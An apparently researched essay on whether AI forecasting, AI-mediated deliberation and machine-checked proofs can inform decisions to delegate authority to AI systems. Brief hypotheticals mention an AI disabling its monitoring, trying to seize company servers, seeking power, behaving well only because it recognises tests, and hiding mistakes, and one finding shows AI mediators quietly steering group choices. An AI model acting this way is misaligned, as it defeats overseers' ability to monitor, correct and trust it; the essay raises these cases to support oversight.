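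Bots also do well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places in August. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since been working with Preseen, an AI forecasting company.

### The old baseline and the market price

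Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the fullest case against the claim of parity. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but several of the paper's points are sound. ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that people made once, in July 2024. Those people worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams, discuss, and revise. Some of the market questions are also less demanding than the label suggests, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

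This is a good reason not to rely on ForecastBench alone, but it is a weaker objection to the overall finding, because the Metaculus professionals answer the same questions at the same time as the bots. Good Judgment cited Metaculus as a place where professionals had won every competition by a large margin, but that margin had almost vanished in the spring tournament. Good Judgment is right that Metaculus's questions are short-term.

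A second objection is that the systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench provides the current market price with each market question. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it returned the exact price. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market and its explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

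Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how many ForecastBench entries add anything to the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and after a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better. The comparison is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days newer than the price in the question. Even against the older price, three quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better than a forecaster who repeated it.

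Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the market. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. The objection therefore applies to both sides and doesn't undermine parity, but it does change which skill is being compared. On market questions, the best people and the best AI system are about equally good at improving slightly on a price that a crowd has already worked out.

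That matters for delegation because there is usually no market on whether a company's new model will sabotage its safety research. The plain models that the Forecasting Research Institute ran scored 51.5 on market questions when they weren't given the price, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. With the price they scored 68.1, while copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools, so the result is weak evidence of how Cassi's system would do without a market. Comparing the forecast with the price improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, or roughly seven months of progress at the pace measured in 2025.

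There is also some direct evidence that AI forecasts contain information that market prices don't. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices on its own, but an average of the two was more accurate than the prices alone. If the system had only copied the prices, averaging would not have improved accuracy.

The best AI forecasters are about as good as the best people on short-term questions with a clear yes-or-no answer. But a decision about delegation depends mostly on other kinds of questions.

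### If we grant this system authority, what follows?

A board deciding whether to let an AI system run its research program wants to know what will happen if it says yes and what will happen if it says no. Each answer is a conditional forecast, which is the probability of an outcome given that some action is taken or event occurs. These forecasts can mislead the board even when both are accurate.

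In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) explains why with the example of an election. Suppose forecasters expect a worse economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The reason could be that Democratic policies hurt the economy. It could also be that the economy is already bad in 2026, which may make the Republicans lose, and then stays bad for another year. In the second case the forecast is correct, but it gives no reason to vote against the Democrats. The early slump is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the condition (a Democratic win) and the outcome (the 2027 economy).

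Delegation has confounders too. Imagine equal numbers of careful and careless software firms, some of which let an AI agent release code without human review. In both groups, this doubles a firm's risk of a serious outage within a year.

| | Share that delegate | Outage risk if they delegate | Outage risk if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| Careless firms | 20% | 20% | 10% |

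The average risk would be 12% if every firm delegated and 6% if none did. But most firms that delegate are careful, so their average risk is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. Most of the others are careless, and their average risk is 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.4%. A well-calibrated forecaster who knew only whether a firm had delegated would correctly give the delegating firms a lower risk, and a manager could easily and wrongly conclude that delegation makes firms safer.

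The 7.2% is P(Y | X), the probability of outcome Y among cases where X happens. The 12% is P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen, regardless of why it would normally happen. A decision-maker needs the second, which is a causal forecast. Some forecasting companies already separate the two. FutureSearch's user guide *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs readers to a different function when the condition is a choice they control.

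Here the causal forecast was easy to calculate, because the table showed the confounder. One can forecast the outcome separately for careful and careless firms and then average over all firms, whether or not they would have delegated. The experts Alexander spoke to at the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI could do this on a much larger scale. Ten yes-or-no background variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel, but an AI forecaster could handle them at modest expense. At least one company tries something similar, though nobody has studied how well it works. The method also requires someone to think of the right variables. For example, if an AI system behaves well in tests because it can tell they are tests, averaging over other variables will not reveal this.

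The evidence on conditional forecasts is thin and not very encouraging. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute tested AI systems and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, partly, it seemed, because they didn't quite understand what conditional questions mean. The experts expect gradual improvement, not a sudden jump. As of November 2026, they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions, and they wouldn't guess whether it was better or worse than an average smart person. A better measurement should be available in a few months.

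Part of the difficulty is that these forecasts can rarely be checked. A forecast of what will happen if a company grants authority to an AI system can be scored only if the company grants it. If a tool warns against delegating to a system and the company listens, nobody finds out whether the warning was justified. Over time, people would learn how the systems the tool cleared turned out, but almost nothing about how the others would have performed.

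### Experiments in Freeciv

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasters on Freeciv, a free strategy game in which civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. Computer players play to turn 60. The forecaster then gets a report of about 300 lines, with maps, and answers questions about the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether one civilization will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and run the copy, so they can see what happens both with and without the change.

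The study tested two changes, switching a civilization's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. It compared models' forecasts with and without being told about the change. Being told about the change moved the forecasts closer, on average, to what happened in the changed game, for all nine models and both changes. The gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062, but the models had some idea of what each change would cause.

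In a further check, Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, scored 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question included an empty condition that changed nothing. When the condition was the real switch to a republic, it scored 0.360, much worse than answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the model responds to the content of the condition and is not just thrown off by the word "if". That seems right, but the reason for the poor score is unclear. The changed games may have been harder to predict, or the model may have drawn the wrong conclusions from the change.

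Forecasting far ahead was difficult even when the game was unchanged. Across the nine models, the average score worsened from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210, which is again worse than always saying 50%. All nine date from 2025, so newer models may well do better. Lee and colleagues describe the experiments with changed games as demonstrations, too small to support firm conclusions. The computer players in Freeciv also follow fixed rules. But an AI system may behave differently because it has been given authority, and a delegator most needs to foresee that effect.

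Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found a different weakness using the same game. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, they asked models for a range of values, such as how much gold a treasury would hold, instead of a yes or no. More capable models gave more accurate ranges at 30 turns but less accurate ones at 210 turns, with the correlation between capability and accuracy falling from +0.67 to −0.42. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models still did better.

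More capable models can make worse forecasts when growth speeds up and then breaks. They detect the trend and raise the top of their forecast range to follow it, so they miss by more when it ends. Greater capability went with worse forecasts in simulated epidemics and on US measles records from 1928 to 1962, but with better forecasts in a control with steady linear growth and the same kind of crash. Telling the models what the data described fixed the problem for Covid but did not help with hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

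A delegator needs to know how large a loss might be as well as whether one will occur, and high scores on yes-or-no questions don't guarantee good estimates of size. Most of the evidence that AI forecasters have caught up comes from yes-or-no questions. Metaculus also includes some numerical questions, and its bots did slightly better than the professionals on those in the spring. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about ranges to ForecastBench in the fall of 2026.

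### Forecasts about AI itself

Many questions about delegation depend on how capable AI will be in a year or two, but Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, before the end of the year.

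When an event happens after a 5% forecast, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But the misses keep going in the same direction, which is more worrying. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* reviews predictions about AI made in mid-January. By early March, the prediction for the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time already looked clearly too conservative. The forecast that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal seemed to have failed by the summer, though on a closer look that was less clear.

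AI forecasting arrived sooner than many expected. The statistician Nate Silver had guessed that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen said one to two years. The trend line that Bastani and colleagues drew in October 2025 was only about four months too slow, and the July result fell well inside their margin of error.

Some experts don't think forecasting AI poses a special problem. There is a reasonable case for that view, because forecasts about AI are not independent. If overall progress is faster than expected, dozens of forecasts fail together, which is closer to one mistake than to dozens. But progress has surprised forecasters repeatedly, and they had time to adjust between surprises. Favoring the status quo, as Metaculus instructs its bots to do, would produce this kind of error in a field that changes quickly.

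Correcting for this by raising every forecast about AI would be risky. When Merrill and colleagues gave models bare numbers that were growing fast, the models overshot. AI progress is also fast and could slow abruptly, for example if money or computing power ran short. A more cautious response is to make delegation plans that don't depend on when a capability arrives. A company might base its oversight rules on what a model can do when tested, so that the rules still apply if a capability arrives a year early.

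Forecasters have been least reliable on AI, and this matters more because their forecasts may have the most influence there. Alexander expects AI safety researchers and funders to take forecasts seriously, more so than politicians do.

### Choosing which questions to ask

Even perfect forecasts are of little use if they answer the wrong questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find better questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change it. Later questions could assume that an earlier event had happened, so the answers formed a branching tree. The interviews produced 75 questions with precise criteria. One is whether, by 2050, an AI developer will have to spend more than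 $5 million to disable an AI that has been seeking power, for instance by acquiring resources or manipulating people.

Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their view of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each question's value of information, which depends on how much the answer is expected to change a person's belief. A question about an event that would completely change someone's mind still scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen.

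For example, suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI system is unfit for more authority, and the board is considering three questions.

| Question | Chance of yes | Chance that the system is unfit after yes | After no | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will testers catch it disabling its monitoring this year? | 20% | 34% | 4% | 9.6 points |
| Will it openly try to seize control of the company's servers? | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 1.6 points |
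| Will its maker's revenue double? | 50% | 11% | 9% | 1 point |

The second question sounds the most important, but the first is worth much more because the board might really learn something from it. (McCaslin and colleagues use a more elaborate measure than the average change, but it also weighs each change by how likely it is.)

A question's value to the board also depends on whether an answer could change its decision. With the same stakes as before, the board should delegate only if the chance that the system is unfit is below about 4.8%. The chance starts at 10%, so the board waits. A reassuring answer to the first question lowers the chance to 4%, and the board can delegate. No answer to either of the other two questions would bring it below the threshold, so they have no value for this decision.

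McCaslin and colleagues compared some of their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). Their best question, about whether AI will cause large-scale deaths and the response will be ineffective, reached 6.34% of the highest possible score, so no single question came close to settling the matter. The best popular question reached only 0.28%, which means people had been putting most of their effort into questions from which they could learn very little about this risk.

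The study was small, and its forecasters had to give quick answers about remote, unlikely events. The result also depends on the superforecasters' own predictions of what would change their minds, and the questions only start to resolve in 2030. People may be more stubborn than they predicted, or may find good reasons to explain a warning away. The two groups also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Superforecasters tended to prefer questions about concrete harm, while the experts cared more about whether AI had become highly capable or whether anyone had aligned it. A board that waits for concrete harm before changing its view may already have delegated by the time that evidence arrives.

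The method took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews to conduct and 75 questions to write, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of it. An AI tool could then propose and rank hundreds of questions about a particular delegation, and a company could start collecting answers to the best ones months before it has to decide.

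## AI-assisted deliberation and agreement about acceptable risk

Suppose a forecaster the board trusts says there is a 97% chance that an AI system is fit for more authority. The board members can all believe this number and still vote differently. A member who accepts the stakes used earlier, with a loss 20 times the gain, needs a chance of at least 95.2% and votes yes, while a member who thinks the loss would be 100 times the gain needs at least 99.0% and votes no.

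People deciding whether to delegate a decision to AI may disagree about facts, such as how many customers a failure would affect. They may also disagree about values, such as how bad it is to harm those customers and whether a gain for shareholders can justify a risk to people who never agreed to it. Some people also want humans to make certain decisions, such as sentencing in court, even if an AI would make fewer mistakes. Forecasters can't settle these questions about values, because no later event will show who was right. But the people affected can discuss them, and AI might make those discussions cheaper and open them to many more people.

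### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers mostly at Google DeepMind built from Chinchilla, a language model of 2022. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the UK. It works like a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes something they might all accept:

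1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election. Everyone's vote counts equally, and near-identical candidates can't split the vote.
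5. The participants rank the statements that the system returns, and each privately writes a critique of the winner.
6. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

All this took about 15 minutes per question. In the last step, people chose the revised statement about two thirds of the time.

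Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The mediators were amateurs, so a professional might have done better. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

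The study measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue. A group of five that splits four to one scores 60, and one that splits three to two scores 20. Across three rounds of the experiment with 1,692 people, average agreement rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the rise is equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. In the first round, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

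Another 372 people only read and rated each other's opinions, and their agreement didn't change. So seeing other views doesn't by itself explain why the mediated groups converged. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that private mediation helps whether a person or an AI does it. The AI's main advantage may be that it writes a statement in seconds.

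On average 29% of a group held the minority view, and the machine's revised statements gave that view a weight of 36%, more than its share of the group. The team also repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, and agreement again rose. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country went from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't move.

### Criticisms and successors

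Several critics objected in 2025 to making agreement the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argued that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, in which people should reason and speak for themselves. Palomo Hernández added that choosing what to optimize and how to combine opinions already assumes a view of what deliberation is for.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay on the system, partly answers this by arguing that common ground can include a clear account of what a group still disagrees about. Such an account would probably be more useful for decisions about risk. A hospital learns more from "we agree that the AI may book appointments, but disagree about whether it may cancel them" than from a paragraph about balancing safety and efficiency that everyone can sign.

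The gain in agreement did not carry over to a later experiment with live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three divided real donations, $7,200 in total, among charities after five-minute text chats. In the main comparison, 675 people talked with an AI that summarized the discussion, with an AI that looked for problems such as premature agreement, and with no AI. Neither AI significantly increased consensus. The groups already agreed closely after talking by themselves, with a median score of 91 out of 100 in the first round, so the AI had little room to help and the result is weak evidence about harder disputes.

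Newer systems try to save the participants' time as well as the mediator's. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people who use a mediator like the Habermas Machine must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so it has AI agents deliberate for them. This itself delegates small decisions to AI, since the agent chooses which arguments and concessions to make.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-assisted deliberation on questions about AI safety. An agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views with other people's agents, while another AI drafts the policy. The team first ran 1,000 discussions with simulated people about how to govern swarms of AI agents, and in every one the agents agreed on a text at the earliest possible round. They then switched to dividing a fixed budget among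 four priorities, which made real disagreement visible. Discussions about acceptable risk probably need something similar, because almost everyone can endorse "human approval for high-stakes actions" if nobody has to say which actions those are.

In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, agents had more influence if their users told them to write more or cooperate less. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude also had more influence. A person could therefore gain influence over a shared decision by writing a pushier prompt or paying for a different model.

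The team then had 746 real people try three methods. On a ten-point scale, they gave an average of 7.6 to personally joining a discussion with AI agents, 6.9 to having an agent represent them, and 6.1 to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tests whether AI agents can replace people in deliberation about risk. It uses the case of a 2017 panel of South Korean citizens who considered whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. The researchers built 498 AI agents from the survey answers of real respondents and had them debate in groups of six. The agents failed to reproduce either the panel's starting opinions or how those opinions changed. These simulations are a poor substitute for asking people, though an agent that speaks for someone who can correct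 it may still be useful.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

The social network X uses its Community Notes program to look for agreement among far more people than a mediator could interview. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, a method called bridging-based ranking.

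Suppose 100 people rate two notes, and 80 of the raters lean left.

| | Approval among 80 left-leaning raters | Approval among 20 right-leaning raters | Overall approval | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 |

A majority vote would favor note A. A simple bridging algorithm instead explains each rating as

h + s × v,

where v is the rater's viewpoint (−1 for left, +1 for right), s is the note's slant, and h is how helpful it is apart from its slant. For note A, the ratings fit if h is 0.5 and s is −0.5, which gives 1 for raters on the left and 0 for raters on the right. Note B has no slant, so its h is 0.7, and it wins. The real algorithm infers viewpoints from people's past ratings. It also gives lower scores to notes that few people have rated.

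A company could rank proposed limits on an AI system in the same way, to find those that both its engineers and its safety staff accept. But the algorithm protects a minority only if it groups people by the conflict that matters for the decision. For example, a rule that both left and right like may still be bad for patients if the real conflict is between patients and hospitals.

Since September 2025, X has also let AI systems write notes, but only humans rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labor. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that raters approved, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. On 42% of the posts with an approved note, only AI had written one. Miller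 and colleagues, who work on the program at SpaceXAI, take this as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative. It could also mean that people write fewer notes when an AI usually writes one first.

An outside test, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), was also fairly encouraging. Li and Bakker had their own AI system write 1,614 notes on X posts over three months and compared them with human notes on the same posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher, but this advantage shrank toward both political extremes, and faster on the right. X showed only 13% of the AI notes, against 18% of the human ones, because the rest didn't gain enough approval. This seems to be partly because the AI could only write notes after users flagged a post, so its notes came later and got fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a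 post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

These ratings measure helpfulness, and a note can seem helpful but be wrong. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97% of the notes examined on Covid and vaccines were entirely accurate, so on that subject helpful notes were usually accurate too. But SpaceXAI tunes its AI writer to produce notes that raters approve. If people on both sides share a mistaken belief, the tuning will favor notes that fit that belief.

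### What people say AI may decide

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about what AI agents should be allowed to do. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes this deliberative poll, which Stanford ran with Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a representative sample of people, give them balanced information, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Academics and civil society groups checked the briefing materials. Participants didn't have to reach agreement.

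Software moderated the discussions. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how Stanford's platform manages the speaking order and agenda for video groups of about 8 to 15 people, privately encourages quiet people to speak, and can suggest arguments that the group has hardly discussed. In a randomized trial in Finland, opinions shifted by similar amounts on this platform, in human-moderated video calls, and in human-moderated face-to-face meetings. That suggests the automated moderator didn't distort the results much, although automated and human moderators can also produce equal shifts for different reasons.

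The participants favored AI agents for repetitive, low-risk tasks and were cautious about complex medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as the agent asking for the user's approval before completing an action. This safeguard is sensible, but users who approve everything without reading it are not protected, because they have still handed the decision to the agent.

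Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents the forum's results as a way to understand what people expect, and names no product or rule that the company changed because of them. The forum seems unlikely to govern any company's decision. Britain's consultation on mitochondrial donation, by contrast, informed a decision that Parliament then had to make.

Colorado offered a better chance of influence because the state already had a law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll on that law in October 2025. It included 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups that didn't deliberate. The topics included AI's role in the workplace, healthcare and housing.

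Colorado rewrote the law in 2026, but The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* traces the new framework to a policy working group whose members included the president of the state's chamber of commerce. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the rewrite dropped the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relied on existing discrimination laws instead. The bill does let people ask for human review of a consequential decision that goes against them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary. Participants in a public deliberation might well want that right, but so might the lobbyists and officials in a working group, so including it in the bill isn't evidence that the poll had an effect.

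A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland discussed AI without using AI tools. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 people met for four days in November 2025 and wrote 20 proposals. They summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI's ability to make decisions by itself. Of the 7,000 people the organizers wrote to, 734 answered their survey and 177 of those were willing to attend, so the assembly may have overrepresented people with strong views about AI.

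The Swiss and Stanford participants both wanted people to keep control of important decisions. Their agreement makes it less likely that Stanford's software produced this result, though the two groups answered different questions. Neither group set a numerical limit on risk, such as an acceptable number of serious errors per thousand cases, so a regulator would still have to choose one.

### How a group can agree and be wrong

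Agreement is good evidence about a fact only if people reached their views somewhat independently. If five people each have a 60% chance of being right about whether an AI system can disable its own monitoring, and they judge independently, they all agree only about 9% of the time, but when they do, they are right about 88% of the time. If all five instead rely on the same AI summary, which is right 60% of the time, they always agree but are still right only 60% of the time, so their agreement adds no evidence.

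The Habermas Machine is vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't check facts. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if participants' opinions are ill-informed, the statement it writes may be too. Their representative assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear.

An AI mediator that is supposed to be neutral can also sway a group's decision without anyone noticing. In the charity experiment, Parisi and colleagues found that groups dividing real money gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with one AI facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the other. The transcripts suggest that the AI often repeated and formalized unusual proposals, which then became reference points for the group. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and nobody can say which division of the money was correct.

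Participants preferred having the AI, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but they still differed about as much in how often they spoke. In a smaller comparison of models, Gemini wrote about 540 words per five-minute discussion, while the three humans together wrote about 116. People also reported more trust in the process in the conditions where the AI steered the outcome. Such a mediator could benefit from trust lock-in, where people keep trusting it because it came first, whether or not it deserves their trust.

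A shift of a few percentage points in the risk a group will accept matters most when the decision is close. If the group would accept at most a 4% chance that a system is unfit and the forecast is 5%, the group waits. A summary that repeatedly mentions one member's suggestion to accept 6% might lead the group to go ahead.

The effects of AI persuasion sometimes seem to resemble those of deliberation among people. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six AI models, most of them about policies that earlier deliberative polls had covered. The opinions of those who discussed policies tended to move in the same direction as opinions had in the polls, while those of a control group that talked to the AI about travel did not. But the polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the AI conversations didn't.

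The six models had very similar effects, which is some reassurance that the effects don't come from one company's political bias. But comparing models may not reveal a bias they all share. Hewitt and colleagues offer their benchmark for monitoring AI influence and advise against training models to match it. Deliberating citizens can also be wrong, and a model could learn to produce the same shifts by worse methods.

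Small biases may also add up when one AI mediates between millions of people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a mathematical model and simulations to show how a social network can amplify these biases. The researchers also audited X's "Explain this post" feature, which runs on Grok. It leaned pro-life on posts about abortion, and they traced this to one component of the prompt that X had given the model.

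That finding is a good reason to make a mediator's instructions public. Organizers can also have opposing experts check the briefing materials, as Stanford does, and let people vote privately on the final wording, as the Habermas Machine does. For systems in which agents represent people, Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, though nobody has yet tested how well this works. With little extra effort, organizers could also give the same opinions to mediators from several companies and show the group where the drafts differ. This wouldn't catch errors that all the models share, so the group would still need independent evidence about the facts.

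### How to tell whether deliberation improved a decision

Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) found in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* that an AI assistant that suggested messages improved how people rated political conversations but didn't change their policy positions. Parisi and colleagues recommend separately measuring whether a group agrees more, what it decides, how evenly people take part, and how they feel about the process. Even together, these four measures wouldn't show whether a decision to delegate was a good one.

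For that, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent facts they can score answers against. They could ask many groups to review the same 20 AI systems, 2 of which the researchers know are unfit, and randomly assign each group an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. If approving a fit system gains 1 point and approving an unfit one loses 20, as before, a group that approves all 18 fit systems and one unfit one scores −2, while a group that approves only 10 fit systems scores 10. The first group might well be more united and more satisfied. Researchers could also plant a false claim in one member's briefing and see whether the discussion corrects it or spreads it.

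No score exists for how much risk people should accept, but researchers can check whether a group reasons consistently. The most risk the group will accept shouldn't depend on whether someone describes a system as failing 1% of the time or working 99% of the time. This limit also shouldn't change much with a different mediator, and it should still hold when the researchers ask again a month later.

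*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) uses another possible measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank policy options before and after a discussion. The index compares how much each pair of participants agrees on the considerations with how much they agree on the options. If two people both say that irreversible harm matters most, but only one wants a way to shut the system down, they may have missed something that a better discussion would bring out. The study applies the survey to AI agents, but researchers could give it to a company's board and the people who would bear the risk to see whether both groups would accept the same limit.

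The most convincing test would use real delegations. A regulator could let mediated citizen panels set the review schedule for a random half of its AI pilots, and compare the two halves on harm, benefits and the number of approvals withdrawn. This would take many pilots, because rare errors can easily go unnoticed among a few hundred patients, as in the Utah example.

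## AI-assisted verification and what it can certify

A company's board might accept at most a 4% chance that an AI system is unfit for its job. Verification tools are meant to help check whether the system meets that limit.

Suppose the job is running the company's payroll. A verifier could check three quite different claims:

- A stated property of some software, such as "the payroll program never pays anyone twice in one month". A mathematical proof can settle this for every possible input.
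- The correctness of an answer, such as "this employee owes $412 in tax". An accountant can work out the figure separately and compare.
- The fitness of a system for a role, such as "this AI agent can run the payroll without supervision". This covers months that haven't happened yet, tax rules that nobody has written, and what the agent does when it has a chance to hide a mistake.

A decision to delegate depends mostly on the agent's fitness for the task, which is where ground truth is scarcest. No one can yet verify how the agent will behave next year, and its record so far comes from a time when people were checking its work.

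### How a machine-checked proof works

A person or an AI proving something about a program first writes a formal model, an exact mathematical description of what the program does. They then write a specification, which states the property to prove, and a proof, which is a series of small steps in a language such as Lean. Another program, the proof checker, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. If any step fails, the checker rejects the proof.

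For example, a proof checker can verify that the sum of two even numbers is even. By definition, a number is even if it equals 2k for some whole number k. Any two even numbers can therefore be written as 2i and 2j, where i and j are whole numbers, and the proof rewrites their sum as 2(i + j). The checker confirms that the rules of arithmetic allow this rewriting and that the result fits the definition. The proof covers every pair of even numbers, which testing could not do even with a million pairs.

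Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because the model doesn't have to be reliable. If it produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that experts can examine thoroughly. So a manager can safely use a proof from an AI they don't trust at all, which is true of very little other work.

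Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work. The proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of a computer's software), took 20 person-years. It was 200,000 lines long, for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

AI has made this work much cheaper. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a project with Theorem, a company that specializes in such proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but nobody needs to, because the checker verifies the proofs.

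Claude's proofs establish much less than seL4's. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, while Claude's proofs show only that certain test programs built from the libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library could decode every image wrongly and still pass. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such test programs and hold only for inputs under 64 MB and only in a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a fairly uncommon type of processor.

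Some of these limits are already shrinking. A week later, the security firm Zellic and its partner V12 published the first machine-checked proof to cover the complete run of a standard Linux program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers. Leip (2026) explains in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that the proof is about the final machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

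### What a proof leaves out

A checker can confirm that a statement follows from a model, but not that the model matches the real program or that the statement is what anyone wanted. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example of a faulty statement. Researchers asked an AI system to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9.) The translation made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number makes 3^x equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, a proof that a payroll program never overpays anyone who works fewer than zero hours would be valid but useless, because nobody can work negative hours.

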